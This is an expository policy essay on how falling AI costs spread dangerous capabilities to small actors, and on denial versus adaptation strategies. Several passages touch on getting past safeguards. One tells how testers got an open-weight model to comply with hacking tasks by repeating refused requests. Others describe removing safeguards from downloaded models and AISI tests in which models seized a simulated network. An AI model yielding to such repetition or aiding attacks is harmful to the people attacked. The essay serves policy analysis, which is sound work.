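# Can defenses be ready before dangerous AI becomes cheap?

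## What falling costs mean and how much time they leave

In AI policy, diffusion is the spread of an ability from the developer that first achieves it to many others. Policy researchers worry most about the diffusion of abilities that help attackers, such as breaking into protected computer networks or guiding a novice through making a known pathogen. The first AI system with such an ability usually comes from a company that has spent a very large sum on it and can decide who uses it. The ability then becomes cheaper until small actors can afford it, meaning individuals, criminal groups and terrorist groups without the resources of a state or a large company. Whether defenses can be ready by then depends on how quickly the cost falls and how long it takes to build defenses and get people to use them.

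### The frontier and a fixed capability

Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* distinguishes policies aimed at the frontier from policies aimed at a fixed capability. The frontier consists of the most capable AI systems at a given time, so it moves whenever a developer produces something better. A fixed capability is a set level of ability, whichever model has it. An agency that wants to know how close companies are to human-level AI has to follow the frontier, which means watching a few very large projects. An agency that wants to stop a novice from hacking the power grid or engineering smallpox in a garage is concerned with a fixed capability, because a model good enough for that stays good enough after better ones appear.

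Training the most advanced AI models is getting more expensive, even as the cost of reaching any fixed level of capability falls. Developers build a model through training, which adjusts its parameters, or weights, the numbers that determine its behavior. The number of arithmetic operations this takes is the model's training compute, measured in FLOP, and companies at the frontier compete partly by buying more of it. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the cost of the largest training runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts later estimates from the research institute Epoch AI, which are quite uncertain, and finds that the cost of the most expensive run has risen roughly tenfold since GPT-4 in 2023.

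Matching a level of AI performance can become much cheaper once someone has reached it, even as the cost of training the most advanced models rises. OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in cloud compute to train in 2020, according to *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023). Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed the same performance for a tenth of the price. OpenAI's next flagship model, GPT-4, reportedly cost up to $100 million.

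Training is a one-time expense, but every use of the finished model also takes computation. Users pay this running cost as a fee to the developer or as the price of owning or renting chips. Running costs show the same split as training costs between the most capable models and any given level of performance. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, found that much of the progress on standard tests had come from costlier models, while the price of any given score fell five- to tenfold a year. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, estimates that it fell about 13-fold a year.

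The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI systems, gave AI models an attacker's goal. They had to gain administrative control of the research section of a simulated company network, which had no planted weaknesses, and choose their own method. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every completed run at a median cost of $429, and GPT-6.2 Astra did so for $168. These costs come from a laboratory test in which AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended.

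### The access effect and the performance effect

Pilz and colleagues explain both movements with one relationship. A developer spends *i* dollars on training compute. Hardware converts those dollars into *b* = *h*(*i*) operations, and algorithms convert the operations into the finished model's performance, *p* = *g*(*b*), provided the developer has enough training data. Performance is therefore *p* = *g*(*h*(*i*)). They call this combined function compute investment efficiency, and it rises over time at every level of spending because chips and algorithms both improve.

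Falling costs have two effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance takes less money to reach, so more actors can reach it. The performance effect is that a given budget buys higher performance. Large spenders benefit from the performance effect as much as small ones do, so cheaper access for latecomers does not by itself erase the leaders' advantage.

Pilz and colleagues cite two historical trends. The price performance of AI chips doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021, and better algorithms halved the operations needed for a given accuracy on ImageNet, an image-classification test, about every nine months between 2012 and 2022. Together, these trends would halve the cost of reaching a given accuracy about every six and a half months, a 160-fold fall in four years. The actual cost of training a classifier to 93 percent accuracy on ImageNet fell by a similar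 factor, from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021. At the combined rate, a $100 million training run would cost about $600,000 four years later, but image classification is a narrow task and language models may not follow the same trend.

Pilz and colleagues illustrate diffusion with a "Capability X" that a model acquires once its performance passes some threshold. At first nobody can reach the threshold. As efficiency improves, a large company reaches it, then a smaller company with a moderate budget, and finally an individual. By the time the smaller company has X, the large one may have moved on to a more dangerous capability Y. A government preparing for X would then have to prepare for Y as well, possibly before it has finished preparing for X.

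This simple version assumes that each actor's spending stays constant, that all actors share equally in efficiency gains, and that each can use only the models it trains itself. The first two assumptions mostly understate the leaders' advantage, because leaders have raised their spending much faster than others and have stopped publishing many of their methods. The third overstates it, because others can also use models they didn't train. The leaders' advantage also shrinks on tasks where, past a certain point, a better model is of little extra use. Latecomers catch up on tasks like reading handwritten digits, which programs have done with over 99 percent accuracy since the early 2000s.

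Some dangerous capabilities may not appear first among the developers that spend the most. Pilz and colleagues note that AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, took about 10^20 FLOP to train, a thousandth of what GPT-3 took. A specialized biological model of that size could be affordable on a modest budget as soon as someone works out how to build it, so there might be no time to prepare while it is still expensive.

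### How a capability reaches small actors

Falling training costs open only one of four routes to a given level of capability, and it is usually the slowest. A group can train its own model to that level once the access effect has brought the price within its budget. Distillation shortens this route. A developer trains a cheaper model on a stronger model's outputs, and the cheaper model gains part of the stronger one's ability for much less than the stronger one cost to train. The stronger model can be any whose outputs the developer can collect, including one it only pays to use.

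Alternatively, the original developer can publish the weights, creating an open-weight model that anyone can download, run and modify. From then on, everyone else pays only the running cost to use the capability. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes this step as irreversible and notes that users can remove safeguards, copies can circulate, and the developer can no longer monitor use or withdraw the model. The safeguards that remain are weak. When the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused one of AISI's hacking tasks, the testers repeated the request a few times until it complied.

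The third route is theft. Pilz and colleagues write that competitors, nation-states and major terrorist groups might break into a leading company and copy its weights. The thief would avoid the whole cost of training but may well keep the weights to itself. In that case, the capability would have spread to one additional powerful actor, but not yet to small ones.

Paid access is the most familiar route. The developer keeps the weights on its own machines and sells use of the model through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send requests and receive answers. The developer can refuse requests, watch for abuse and cut off a customer, so a small actor gets the model's dangerous abilities only if those safeguards fail.

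Wide access arrives as soon as any one of these routes opens, and measures that close one may do nothing about another. Limits on chips slow retraining, but they cannot remove copies of a model that thousands of people have already downloaded. Good security at a company protects against theft but doesn't help if a rival publishes an equally capable model. Wide access can also come sooner without any new model. AISI cautioned in its network test that better supporting software, larger budgets or a human steering the model could improve the results, and Toner worries about new techniques that suddenly make models already in circulation much better at hacking.

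### Two clocks

Toner's name for the time available is the adaptation buffer. It runs from the date on which people recognize that a dangerous capability is coming to the date on which small actors have wide access to it. Call its length B:

B = date of wide access − date of recognition

People can recognize a danger before the capability exists if the forecast is clear enough to act on. Toner thought this had already happened for models that help novices create known pathogens. She cited OpenAI's statement that its models were "on the cusp" of giving meaningful help of that sort, and concluded that the buffer had already begun.

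Other researchers use similar terms for shorter periods. Pilz and colleagues' "critical period" begins when a developer first discovers a dangerous capability. AISI's "preparation time" begins when defenders can use the best closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private, and ends when comparable abilities may become available without the same safeguards. AISI reports that open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months on hacking. This gap covers only the later part of B and excludes any months of warning from a forecast. Developers do not always find every dangerous ability in testing, as Pilz and colleagues point out, and some may become apparent only after a model is widely available, in which case there is no warning and B is zero or negative.

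The other clock, D, is the time it takes to design, fund, produce and adopt a defense. Defenses include tools that block an attack, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also includes measures that keep critical systems working during a shock and others that change those systems so that the next shock does less damage. Many of these defenses involve no AI, including stockpiles of protective equipment and screening of orders for synthetic DNA.

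D includes adoption because a defense protects nobody until people install it, staff it or follow it, which can take longer than inventing it. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports the view of Papadatos, a critic of open release, that a ransomware crew can change its tactics in a week but a hospital cannot.

A defense is in time if D is no longer than B. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) uses much the same comparison. It says the net risk of publishing a model's weights depends on whether defenses adapt faster than open-weight models improve and faster than attackers gain access to them. The same model can therefore be tolerable for a well-prepared society but not for a less prepared one.

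In an invented example, researchers recognize that a capability is coming 6 months before any model has it, and small actors have wide access 6 months after the first model has it. B is therefore 12 months. The defense takes 18 months and work on it begins on the day of recognition, so society is exposed for the first 6 months of wide access. The table compares this case with three ways of closing the gap, with months counted from the day the capability first exists.

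| Case | Recognition, and start of work | Defense ready | Wide access | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 6 months before | month 12 | month 6 | 6 months |
| Recognition and work 6 months earlier | 12 months before | month 6 | month 6 | none |
| Wide access 6 months later | 6 months before | month 12 | month 12 | none |
| Defense takes 12 months instead of 18 | 6 months before | month 6 | month 6 | none |

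Starting 6 months earlier and delaying wide access by 6 months have the same effect because each adds 6 months to B. When D is larger than B, the exposure is D minus B, so adding a month to B or building the defense a month faster shortens the exposure by a month. If officials recognize a danger and then take half a year to approve a budget, that half year counts toward D.

Starting a month earlier and delaying wide access by a month add the same amount of time, but they have different drawbacks. An earlier start means spending money based on a forecast that may be wrong. Delaying wide access makes legitimate users wait too, and it requires keeping all four routes closed throughout the delay. Heim and Pilz, in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, nonetheless think it may sometimes be rational for governments to "buy time", including by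 limiting irresponsible actors' access to compute.

The example is also simpler than any real case. Access widens gradually, and a state that steals the weights may have the capability on the first day, well before the buffer ends. Defenses also arrive gradually, usually first at the organizations with the most money.

There are three competing views on what to do with this interval. Some people want to deny small actors access permanently, or for as long as possible. Others, including Toner, expect wide access to arrive and want to use a limited delay to prepare for it. A third group wants to build defensive technology first, shortening D by speeding up protective inventions relative to dangerous ones. The three groups disagree about how fast the cost of a dangerous capability falls, whether defenders with better models can hold off many weaker attackers, how soon software and biological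 defenses can be in use, and how much time a temporary limit on computing power could provide.

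## The case for denying access

People who want to deny small actors access to dangerous AI start from the worst attacks such actors could carry out, such as releasing a pathogen that spreads from person to person. The fullest case is in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher; Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google; and Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer. They want to keep the most dangerous AI from "rogue actors", meaning terrorist groups and small pariah states. This category is slightly wider than small actors because it includes some governments.

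### The argument step by step

The argument begins with a forecast that AI will let people with little training do what only experts or governments could do before. Hendrycks and colleagues cite AI systems that, without safeguards against bioweapons, outscore experts on many virology tests. They also expect AI to automate much of the skilled work behind attacks on power grids and water systems. But answering test questions is much easier than making a pathogen in a laboratory. Horowitz and Kahn, in AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), consider it uncertain whether AI gives low-skilled people the knowledge to build weapons of mass destruction.

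The case for denying access also depends on the claim that some people would use such an ability. In 1995 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring more than 5,000. The cult had limited expertise, and Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a similar group with help from AI could do far more harm.

A single successful attack could be catastrophic, because biological agents copy themselves and a small release can grow into a worldwide epidemic. The number of groups with access therefore matters even if almost none of them would attack. Suppose, for illustration, that each group with access has a 1 in 10,000 chance of carrying out a catastrophic attack in a given year, independently of the others. With *n* groups, the chance of at least one such attack that year is 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^*n*, or about 1 percent for 100 groups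 and 63 percent for 10,000. Denying access keeps *n* small, while defenses lower each group's chance of success.

Hendrycks and colleagues do not expect those defenses to be ready. Developing a cure takes longer than making a new threat, and many viruses still have no cure. Operators of power and water systems sometimes leave known software flaws open for years because they can't interrupt service or because the software's developer has gone out of business. An attacker needs only one flaw that the defenders missed. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that frequently updated software, such as the Chrome browser, can be more resilient. Their claim that attackers have the advantage therefore applies to biology and critical infrastructure much more than to software in general.

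States might instead deter attacks by threatening to retaliate. Hendrycks and colleagues think that threats of sabotage can restrain rival superpowers, but they consider terrorists less predictable, and AI-assisted attacks may be hard to trace. If threats cannot deter a group, governments have to limit its ability to attack.

They use this to derive a rule for any technology with both peaceful and harmful uses. If it helps defenders more than attackers, everyone should have it. If it helps attackers more and the harm could become catastrophic, governments should limit access. If it helps attackers more but the harm stays local, they consider the case debatable.

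Pilz and colleagues reach a similar conclusion more cautiously. They expect that developers with the best models will usually be able to help defend everyone else, but they note that even a very capable protein predictor may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker model. They think governments may have to limit the spread of a capability if it strongly favors attackers, or if the defense against it would be too invasive, such as monitoring private messages to protect people from AI manipulation. They warn that full control may not be possible even with global coordination and strict oversight of computing power.

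### Three sets of controls

Hendrycks and colleagues propose controls on the three things a rogue actor could use to obtain a dangerous capability: AI chips, the weights of a capable model, and the services that developers sell to the public.

Hendrycks and colleagues call the controls on chips compute security. It aims to track every high-end AI chip and stop smugglers from delivering chips to rogue actors, who could use them to train or run their own models. Sellers would need a license that names the chips, the buyer and any planned transfer, and inspectors would check the chips' locations against the records. Manufacturers could also update the software built into the chips so that each chip estimates its own location from signal delays, to within tens to hundreds of kilometers. A chip would shut down if it was in the wrong country or missed a periodic renewal of its authorization. Hendrycks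 and colleagues expect these features to reduce the number of working smuggled chips but not to eliminate them. According to *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), manufacturers might accept such features in return for access to more markets.

Information security protects model weights and the research ideas behind them from theft and leaks. Companies would give access to the weights only to employees who need it, vet new staff more thoroughly, and watch for insiders who might release a model because they believe everyone should have it. Hendrycks and colleagues want these measures to stop well-resourced terrorist groups and ideological insiders. They do not try to keep out a superpower's intelligence services. Doing so could take years and would drive away many of the foreign researchers American companies depend on.

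*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) argues that company security is unlikely to withstand a well-resourced state, but that a state which steals research secrets could then guard them against further spread. Nobody can guard published weights this way, so Hendrycks and colleagues propose an international red line against releasing the weights of any model with the skills of an expert virologist.

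Hendrycks and colleagues use the term "AI security" for safeguards on models that the public can use but the developer still controls. Developers train these models to refuse dangerous requests and add filters that check requests and answers. They can also build in "circuit breakers", which interrupt a model when its internal processing involves weapons. Hendrycks and colleagues report that some systems with these protections withstood tens of thousands of attempts before anyone got past them. Developers would also verify their customers' identities, so that a virologist with a legitimate need could get answers that an anonymous user could not. Hendrycks and colleagues would make developers partly liable for catastrophic misuse rather than license them, because best practices change too quickly for most agencies to keep up.

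These controls don't cover distillation well, because it takes far fewer chips than the original training did and doesn't require stealing the weights. Developers would have to detect it from the pattern of a paying customer's requests.

### Whether rivals would cooperate

A rogue actor can choose the least protected model available from any country. *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) cites an evaluation in which the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.5 was less reliable than American models at refusing requests for help making bioweapons. In Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors*, a set of essays by American and Chinese participants in an unofficial dialogue, Kyle Chan calls the search for the least restrictive system "safety arbitrage." He proposes that the United States and China agree on shared limits for what models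 will do in cyber, chemical and biological work, and that they exchange information about people who have tried to misuse models.

Hendrycks and colleagues expect self-interest to lead both the United States and China to guard AI chips. They cite a precedent from after the Soviet Union collapsed, when the United States helped Russia secure enriched uranium and chemical weapons because neither government would gain if terrorists obtained them.

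The US and Chinese governments have shown some interest. In May 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that they would set up a protocol to make sure non-state actors "don't get a hold of these models" (MacCarthy and Schonander 2026, *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*). In September the two sides agreed to a continuing dialogue and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan 2026) points out that these arrangements include no enforcement or verification.

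The United States and China have done more to deny access to each other. In June the United States ordered Anthropic to restrict foreign access to its Fable and Mythos models. By mid-July it had lifted the order for Fable 5, the version with more safeguards, but still limited Mythos 5 to approved American users. According to *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (MacCarthy, 2026), China is moving toward requiring its most capable models to stay closed, partly because its leaders fear that the United States could use them against Chinese networks. If China follows through, terrorists and criminals would also be unable to download those models.

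Other incentives favor open release. MacCarthy and Schonander note that almost all of China's models are open and that the Trump administration's AI plan encourages open models. They advise Washington not to press China on this in the talks, since Beijing would see the pressure as an attempt to weaken its industry. In September, Bessent said that the United States needed more open-source models to compete with China, according to the Associated Press's *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026).

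An agreement on publishing model weights would be easier to verify than one limiting secret development. As The Wire China's *The AI Issue America and China Can Cooperate On Now* (2026) explains, researchers anywhere can download an open-weight model and test whether it meets an agreed standard. A government that allowed a forbidden release would find it hard to hide. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, told Fox News that nobody could verify whether China was keeping its commitments on AI. That is a serious objection to limits on secret development, but it has less force against limits on publishing weights.

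### Why chips are not uranium

Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to treat advanced AI chips like enriched uranium. Few companies can make the chips, inspectors can count them, and developers with more of them can build more capable models. Hendrycks and colleagues cite a correlation of over 95 percent between the computing power used to train a model and its performance on standard tests.

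Horowitz and Kahn reject the comparison for three reasons. AI has uses in almost every part of the economy, so restricting it affects far more legitimate activity than restricting nuclear material. Governments also cannot control any input to AI as tightly as they control uranium and plutonium. Smugglers have reportedly taken large numbers of advanced chips to China, Chinese companies may eventually learn to make their own, and people can copy algorithms and trained models indefinitely. Finally, even an old and crude nuclear weapon transforms a country's position, whereas AI becomes more valuable gradually.

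The last difference matters more for competition between states than for terrorism. A state benefits from each improvement in its AI, whereas someone who wants to make one particular pathogen needs only a fixed level of capability.

Zheng Lefeng, one of the Chinese contributors to the Brookings essays, explains how rules written mainly for states also kept nuclear weapons from terrorists. Governments controlled the critical materials, each state had to police the institutions and people within its borders, and the major powers agreed that nuclear terrorism was unacceptable. Zheng doubts that controls on materials can work for AI, because models, chips and data are spread across civilian life. He would concentrate on keeping the most dangerous capabilities, and the inputs that enable them, from non-state actors rather than attempt comprehensive denial. Michael O'Hanlon, another contributor,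 adds that computers and biological laboratories lack the large, distinctive sites that make arms control easier.

The strongest objection to lasting denial is that developers need less computing power each year to reach a fixed AI capability, whereas a simple bomb needs roughly as much enriched uranium as it did decades ago. Hendrycks and colleagues cite a correlation between computing power and model performance, but that correlation doesn't imply that a given level of performance will keep requiring the same number of chips.

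In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) accepts this objection even though he wants governments to keep the ability to restrain AI. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI. He cites estimates that better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for a given capability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. If a dangerous model takes 10,000 chips to train today, and the type of chip and the length of the training run stay the same, a developer would need about 120 chips after four years at the slowest rate, or three chips after two years at the fastest.

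To keep up, regulators would have to ban ever smaller training runs and monitor ever smaller groups of chips. They might start with a few large data centers, then have to include universities and small companies, and finally individuals. Barnett thinks this would probably become infeasible if one consumer graphics chip were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model. He expects that holding back AI for more than a few months would also require governments to restrict research into better algorithms. They could check compliance by regularly interviewing researchers about their work.

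Controlling a model that already exists is harder still. Barnett writes that a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. The weights of the leading open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, so a government could not prove to others that it had deleted every copy. He therefore wants governments to prevent the training of dangerous models.

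### Denial for a few years and denial forever

Denying access can be useful even if it works for only a few years. Horowitz and Kahn reject the nuclear model, but they say that export controls give a country time before competitors catch up, and that the policy question is how to use it. They are writing about economic and strategic competition, but the same reasoning applies to defense. A government that delays wide access by two years can use the time to stockpile protective equipment or replace outdated software in hospitals. If it does nothing, people are still safer during those two years, but society is no better prepared when the danger arrives.

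Authors who discuss denial have different targets and time spans in mind.

| Author | Who would lose access | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Terrorist groups and small pariah states | Lasting, on the model of controls on nuclear material |
| Zheng, in the Brookings essays | Non-state actors, for the most catastrophic uses | Lasting, through agreements among many countries |
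| Barnett | Everyone, if governments judge further development too dangerous | As long as governments choose, with limits on research if it lasts more than a few months |
| Pilz and colleagues | Irresponsible and malicious actors | Long enough to prepare, or outright where a capability strongly favors attackers |
| Horowitz and Kahn | Countries subject to export controls | A limited window, because they do not think controls can stop diffusion |

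The claim that denial can last goes much further than the limited delay Toner accepts, and the shrinking requirements are the strongest argument against it. For example, an agreement not to publish expert virologist models could hold for years and still fail to prevent access once a small group can afford to train one itself.

Denial is more likely to last for things an attacker needs besides AI. Pilz and colleagues suggest that controls on laboratory equipment and screening of DNA orders could stop people from making dangerous pathogens even after the knowledge is widely available. These physical inputs resemble uranium more than chips do, because a better training algorithm does not remove the need for them.

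## The case for adapting while access is still limited

Toner, an AI policy researcher who used to sit on OpenAI's board, agrees with Hendrycks and colleagues about the danger but not the remedy. She thinks trying to prevent dangerous AI from ever spreading would fail and take away a great deal of people's freedom. She would rather use the adaptation buffer, the time before a dangerous capability reaches small actors, to prepare for its arrival.

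### Toner's strategy

Toner objects to denying access indefinitely because the cost of a given AI capability keeps falling. She compares this to an imagined history in which engineers kept finding ways to build a nuclear bomb from less uranium. Inspectors would eventually have to watch everyone who owned a big enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. With AI, a task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a laptop's gaming chip only a couple of years later.

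Toner sees two ways to lengthen the buffer. One is to delay wide access modestly. Companies already keep their newest models private, and open equivalents follow months or years later. She considers this lag valuable and supports limited, targeted efforts to preserve it. When she presses people who call for nonproliferation, she often finds they want little more than this, such as a delay of a year or two before anyone openly releases a new capability. Part of the dispute therefore comes from advocates describing a temporary delay as if it were permanent.

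The other way is to recognize specific dangers earlier. AI companies run uplift trials, which measure how much a model helps people with the work of making a bioweapon. A clear result gives everyone else a reason to start preparing before a model with the full capability exists.

Toner also suggests ways to use the time. To defend against hacking, governments could teach operators of critical infrastructure about likely attacks and help them change their practices. They could also reward companies for building each new AI ability into widely used defensive software before attackers get it, and plan how the economy would recover from a major attack. To defend against biological attacks, they could screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment, expand disease monitoring, and invest in vaccines and drugs that each work against many pathogens. Toner is not an expert in either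 field and offers these as examples of the scale of effort she has in mind.

In *Helen Toner*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Toner adds examples that involve no AI, including the FBI's ability to detect plots early and the number of places that have test kits. Even where AI does help, she thinks the capability of the best model often matters less than whether someone has built an AI tool that the staff of a water treatment plant can use.

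For this reason she rejects the argument that AI will help defenders more than attackers. Even if it eventually does, she expects a "dangerous transition period", because a disaffected teenager can try a new model as soon as it comes out, long before thousands of infrastructure operators have updated their systems.

Toner acknowledges that the strategy could fail. If several new threats arrive within a few years, together with economic disruption, international crises and AI systems that people struggle to control, she does not "particularly like our chances." The strategy could also fail against a single threat if the buffer were too short or the defenses too hard to install. She limits her argument to misuse by people, because societies have long experience of adapting to dangerous tools but none of adapting to machines more capable than themselves.

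### Avoid, defend, remedy

Toner's list of measures leaves open how to choose among them, and *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) provides a way to organize that choice. The paper distinguishes interventions that change which AI capabilities exist and who can use them from adaptation, which takes the spread of AI as given and reduces the harm that follows. Climate policy makes the same distinction between cutting emissions and preparing for a warmer world. A model that refuses to discuss virology may hinder a terrorist, but it also hinders students and scientists who fight disease. Adaptation avoids this drawback of safeguards.

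Bernardi and colleagues describe harm as a chain of events. A developer creates a capability, it spreads, someone uses it harmfully, the use causes an initial harm, and that harm leads to wider damage. Adaptation can interrupt the last three steps. Avoidance makes the harmful use harder or less attractive, defense reduces the chance that it succeeds, and remedy limits the damage if it does.

One of their examples is a terrorist group that uses AI to attack critical infrastructure. The table applies it to a power grid.

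| Step | What happens | How society can respond |
|---|---|---|
| Use | The group uses AI to attack the computers that run the grid | Avoidance: countries cooperate to track and prosecute cyberterrorists, and agencies get better at spotting intruders |
| Initial harm | The grid goes down | Defense: operators use AI to find and repair flaws, and warn one another about attacks |
| Wider damage | Hospitals lose power, people die and businesses lose money | Remedy: hospitals have backup power, cities rehearse restarting the grid, and a compensation scheme spreads the losses |

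Prosecution counts as avoidance even though it happens after an attack, because the threat of punishment discourages people from trying.

Acting at all three steps helps because the reductions multiply. Expected yearly damage is the number of attempts, times the chance that each succeeds, times the damage from each success. Suppose, with invented figures, that attackers make 10 attempts a year, 20 percent succeed and each success costs $500 million. The expected damage is $1 billion a year. If avoidance, defense and remedy each halve one of the three numbers, it falls to $125 million. If cheaper AI then quadrupled the number of attempts, the expected damage would be $500 million, still half the original amount.

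This reasoning applies better to a power cut, which engineers can repair, than to a contagious disease, where halving each number could still leave an unacceptable risk. Adaptation to disease has to rely more on avoidance.

### From a forecast to a working defense

Bernardi and colleagues describe adaptation as a cycle in which people identify and forecast a risk, compare possible responses, put the best ones into practice, and measure whether they work. People then use the results to reassess the risk. The researchers define resilience as a society's capacity to keep this cycle going.

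Before a developer trains a model, forecasters can use reports of planned large training runs, which suggest where new capabilities are likely to appear. Tests before release show more, and records of use and accidents show what happens in practice. The choice of response then depends on how much each option costs, how well it works and how far it interferes with beneficial activity. Sometimes nobody has invented the right response yet, as was once true of car airbags.

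Bernardi and colleagues report that DARPA and ARPA-H, US agencies that fund defense and health research, expected AI tools for finding software flaws to spread, so they invested beforehand in making infrastructure more secure.

People often know about a risk long before they act. Governments took decades to reduce smoking after its dangers were widely understood. According to Bernardi and colleagues, such delays can happen because the people who need to act don't know what to do, institutions lack money or expertise, or countries fail to coordinate. AI makes delay more harmful because new problems may arrive faster than institutions can handle the old ones.

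### Resilience as the main policy

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, also favor resilience, but they start from a calmer view of AI. In the Knight Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will change society as earlier general-purpose technologies did, no faster than organizations can adopt it.

They think the main defenses against misuse must be outside the model, because a model usually cannot tell what its user intends. A request for a persuasive email looks the same whether it comes from a marketer or a criminal who wants to steal passwords. Email filters, web browsers and operating systems can block the criminal's message or limit what it does, whichever model wrote it. They make the same case for controls on dangerous biological materials.

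Narayanan and Kapoor recommend many policies that would help however AI develops, including early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government. They also favor open models and competition between developers, so that defenders have wide access to AI and society does not depend on a few companies. They are more cautious about these two, because they accept that openness could make a superintelligent AI harder to control.

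They reject denial of access as a general strategy because all protection then depends on keeping the model restricted. If someone leaks the model's weights or finds a cheaper way to train an equivalent, that protection disappears, and a society that relied on it has few other defenses.

Their argument is also about the limits of state power. They returned to it in the Knight Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, who had suggested that AI's unpredictable dangers call for extraordinary measures. Narayanan and Kapoor consider an intervention more extraordinary if it restricts people because of harms that nobody has yet demonstrated, burdens companies for what attackers might do, or relies on emergency powers instead of ordinary lawmaking. They argue that an intervention needs a stronger justification the more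 of these features it has.

By this standard, they consider a voluntary agreement to test models before release fairly mild and accept that it could give defenders more time. They also consider export controls on chips modest. Restrictions on open-weight models or government approval for every release would need much stronger justification.

They cite the US government's attempt to restrict encryption software as a warning. The attempt included a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Courts and later executive decisions reversed the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and commerce. The case shows that a government can misjudge a technology with many legitimate uses. It is less persuasive for a capability that could start an epidemic, because encryption never gave a small group the means to cause deaths on that scale.

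Their standard also affects Toner's proposals unevenly. Stockpiling masks is precautionary but restricts nobody, so it needs no special justification. Delaying the release of an open model restricts a company because of what others might do with it, so Narayanan and Kapoor would ask for stronger evidence.

### How urgent the work is

Toner calls for several ambitious projects "with a real sense of urgency." In his slides based on the essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan expects AI's transformative effects to unfold "over decades." He says of preparation for catastrophic risks, "We have work to do but we're on track."

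Narayanan and Kapoor are less reassuring in their 2026 essay. They write that AI might upset the balance between attackers and defenders, and that schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies will be at real risk. They recall the early internet, when 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. In their account, defenders recovered by improving software and testing, without restrictions on computers, but the transition was painful and government help might have reduced the harm.

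Toner emphasizes programs timed to particular capabilities that forecasters can see coming. Narayanan and Kapoor emphasize the need for governments to fix long-standing weaknesses, such as poor pandemic preparation, and they warn against treating old dangers as AI risks and putting AI-specific measures first.

Narayanan and Kapoor's own theory of slow adoption gives a reason to agree with Toner on urgency. Organizations take a long time to use a new technology because they have to build products, rearrange work and satisfy regulators. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that an attacker can skip this process, so slow adoption mainly holds back defenders. A forecast that AI will take decades to transform the economy is therefore little help in judging how soon a hospital needs protection.

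### Who acts on a warning

Adaptation requires many people to act, but none of these proposals makes anyone responsible for starting. Toner is optimistic partly because so many could contribute, including state and local governments, companies and individuals. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats resilience as a joint task for companies, governments and others, but acknowledges gaps in how they respond to incidents. Sharing a task this widely makes it easy for each participant to wait for the others. An AI company that finds a dangerous ability in testing has no authority over a water utility, and the utility may have neither the money nor the staff to respond.

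Officials also have a reason to hesitate, because acting too early may entrench measures that do not work. But waiting for proof may leave society vulnerable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls this an "evidence dilemma". More than 30 countries and international organizations nominated advisers to the report, but it makes no specific policy recommendations. According to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, the report gives resilience a critical role, with stronger infrastructure, tools that detect AI-generated content and institutions able to respond to new threats. Governments still have to decide when the evidence is strong enough to act on and who will pay.

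*Radical Optionality* starts from the premise that institutions will take years to develop the capacity to govern transformative AI, so society has to begin before the technology arrives. This premise applies especially to hospitals and utilities. Disease monitoring and backup power are among the easiest preparations to justify early because they also help in natural epidemics and storms.

### What happened in 2025 and 2026

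The strategy had an early trial in cybersecurity. In April 2026, Anthropic decided not to release its model Claude Mythos Preview to the public because of its hacking ability, and instead gave access to selected technology partners through a program called Project Glasswing. CPPPE's *The Deferral Trap* explains that the aim was to let defenders get ahead before less responsible actors had equivalent capabilities. In practice, this was an adaptation buffer, although a company created it and chose who could use it.

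Defenders' head start was short. R Street Institute's *Model Panic*, which opposes restrictions on open models, reports that two security firms obtained comparable results within weeks using older open-weight models. But skilled specialists reproduced only some of the results, which is easier than a novice gaining the whole capability, so the longer lag that AISI measured is a better guide to when access will be wide. Narayanan and Kapoor also put the gap at a few months at most. Defenders did not fully use even that time. Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions* finds that the new models sped up the discovery of flaws but not their repair.

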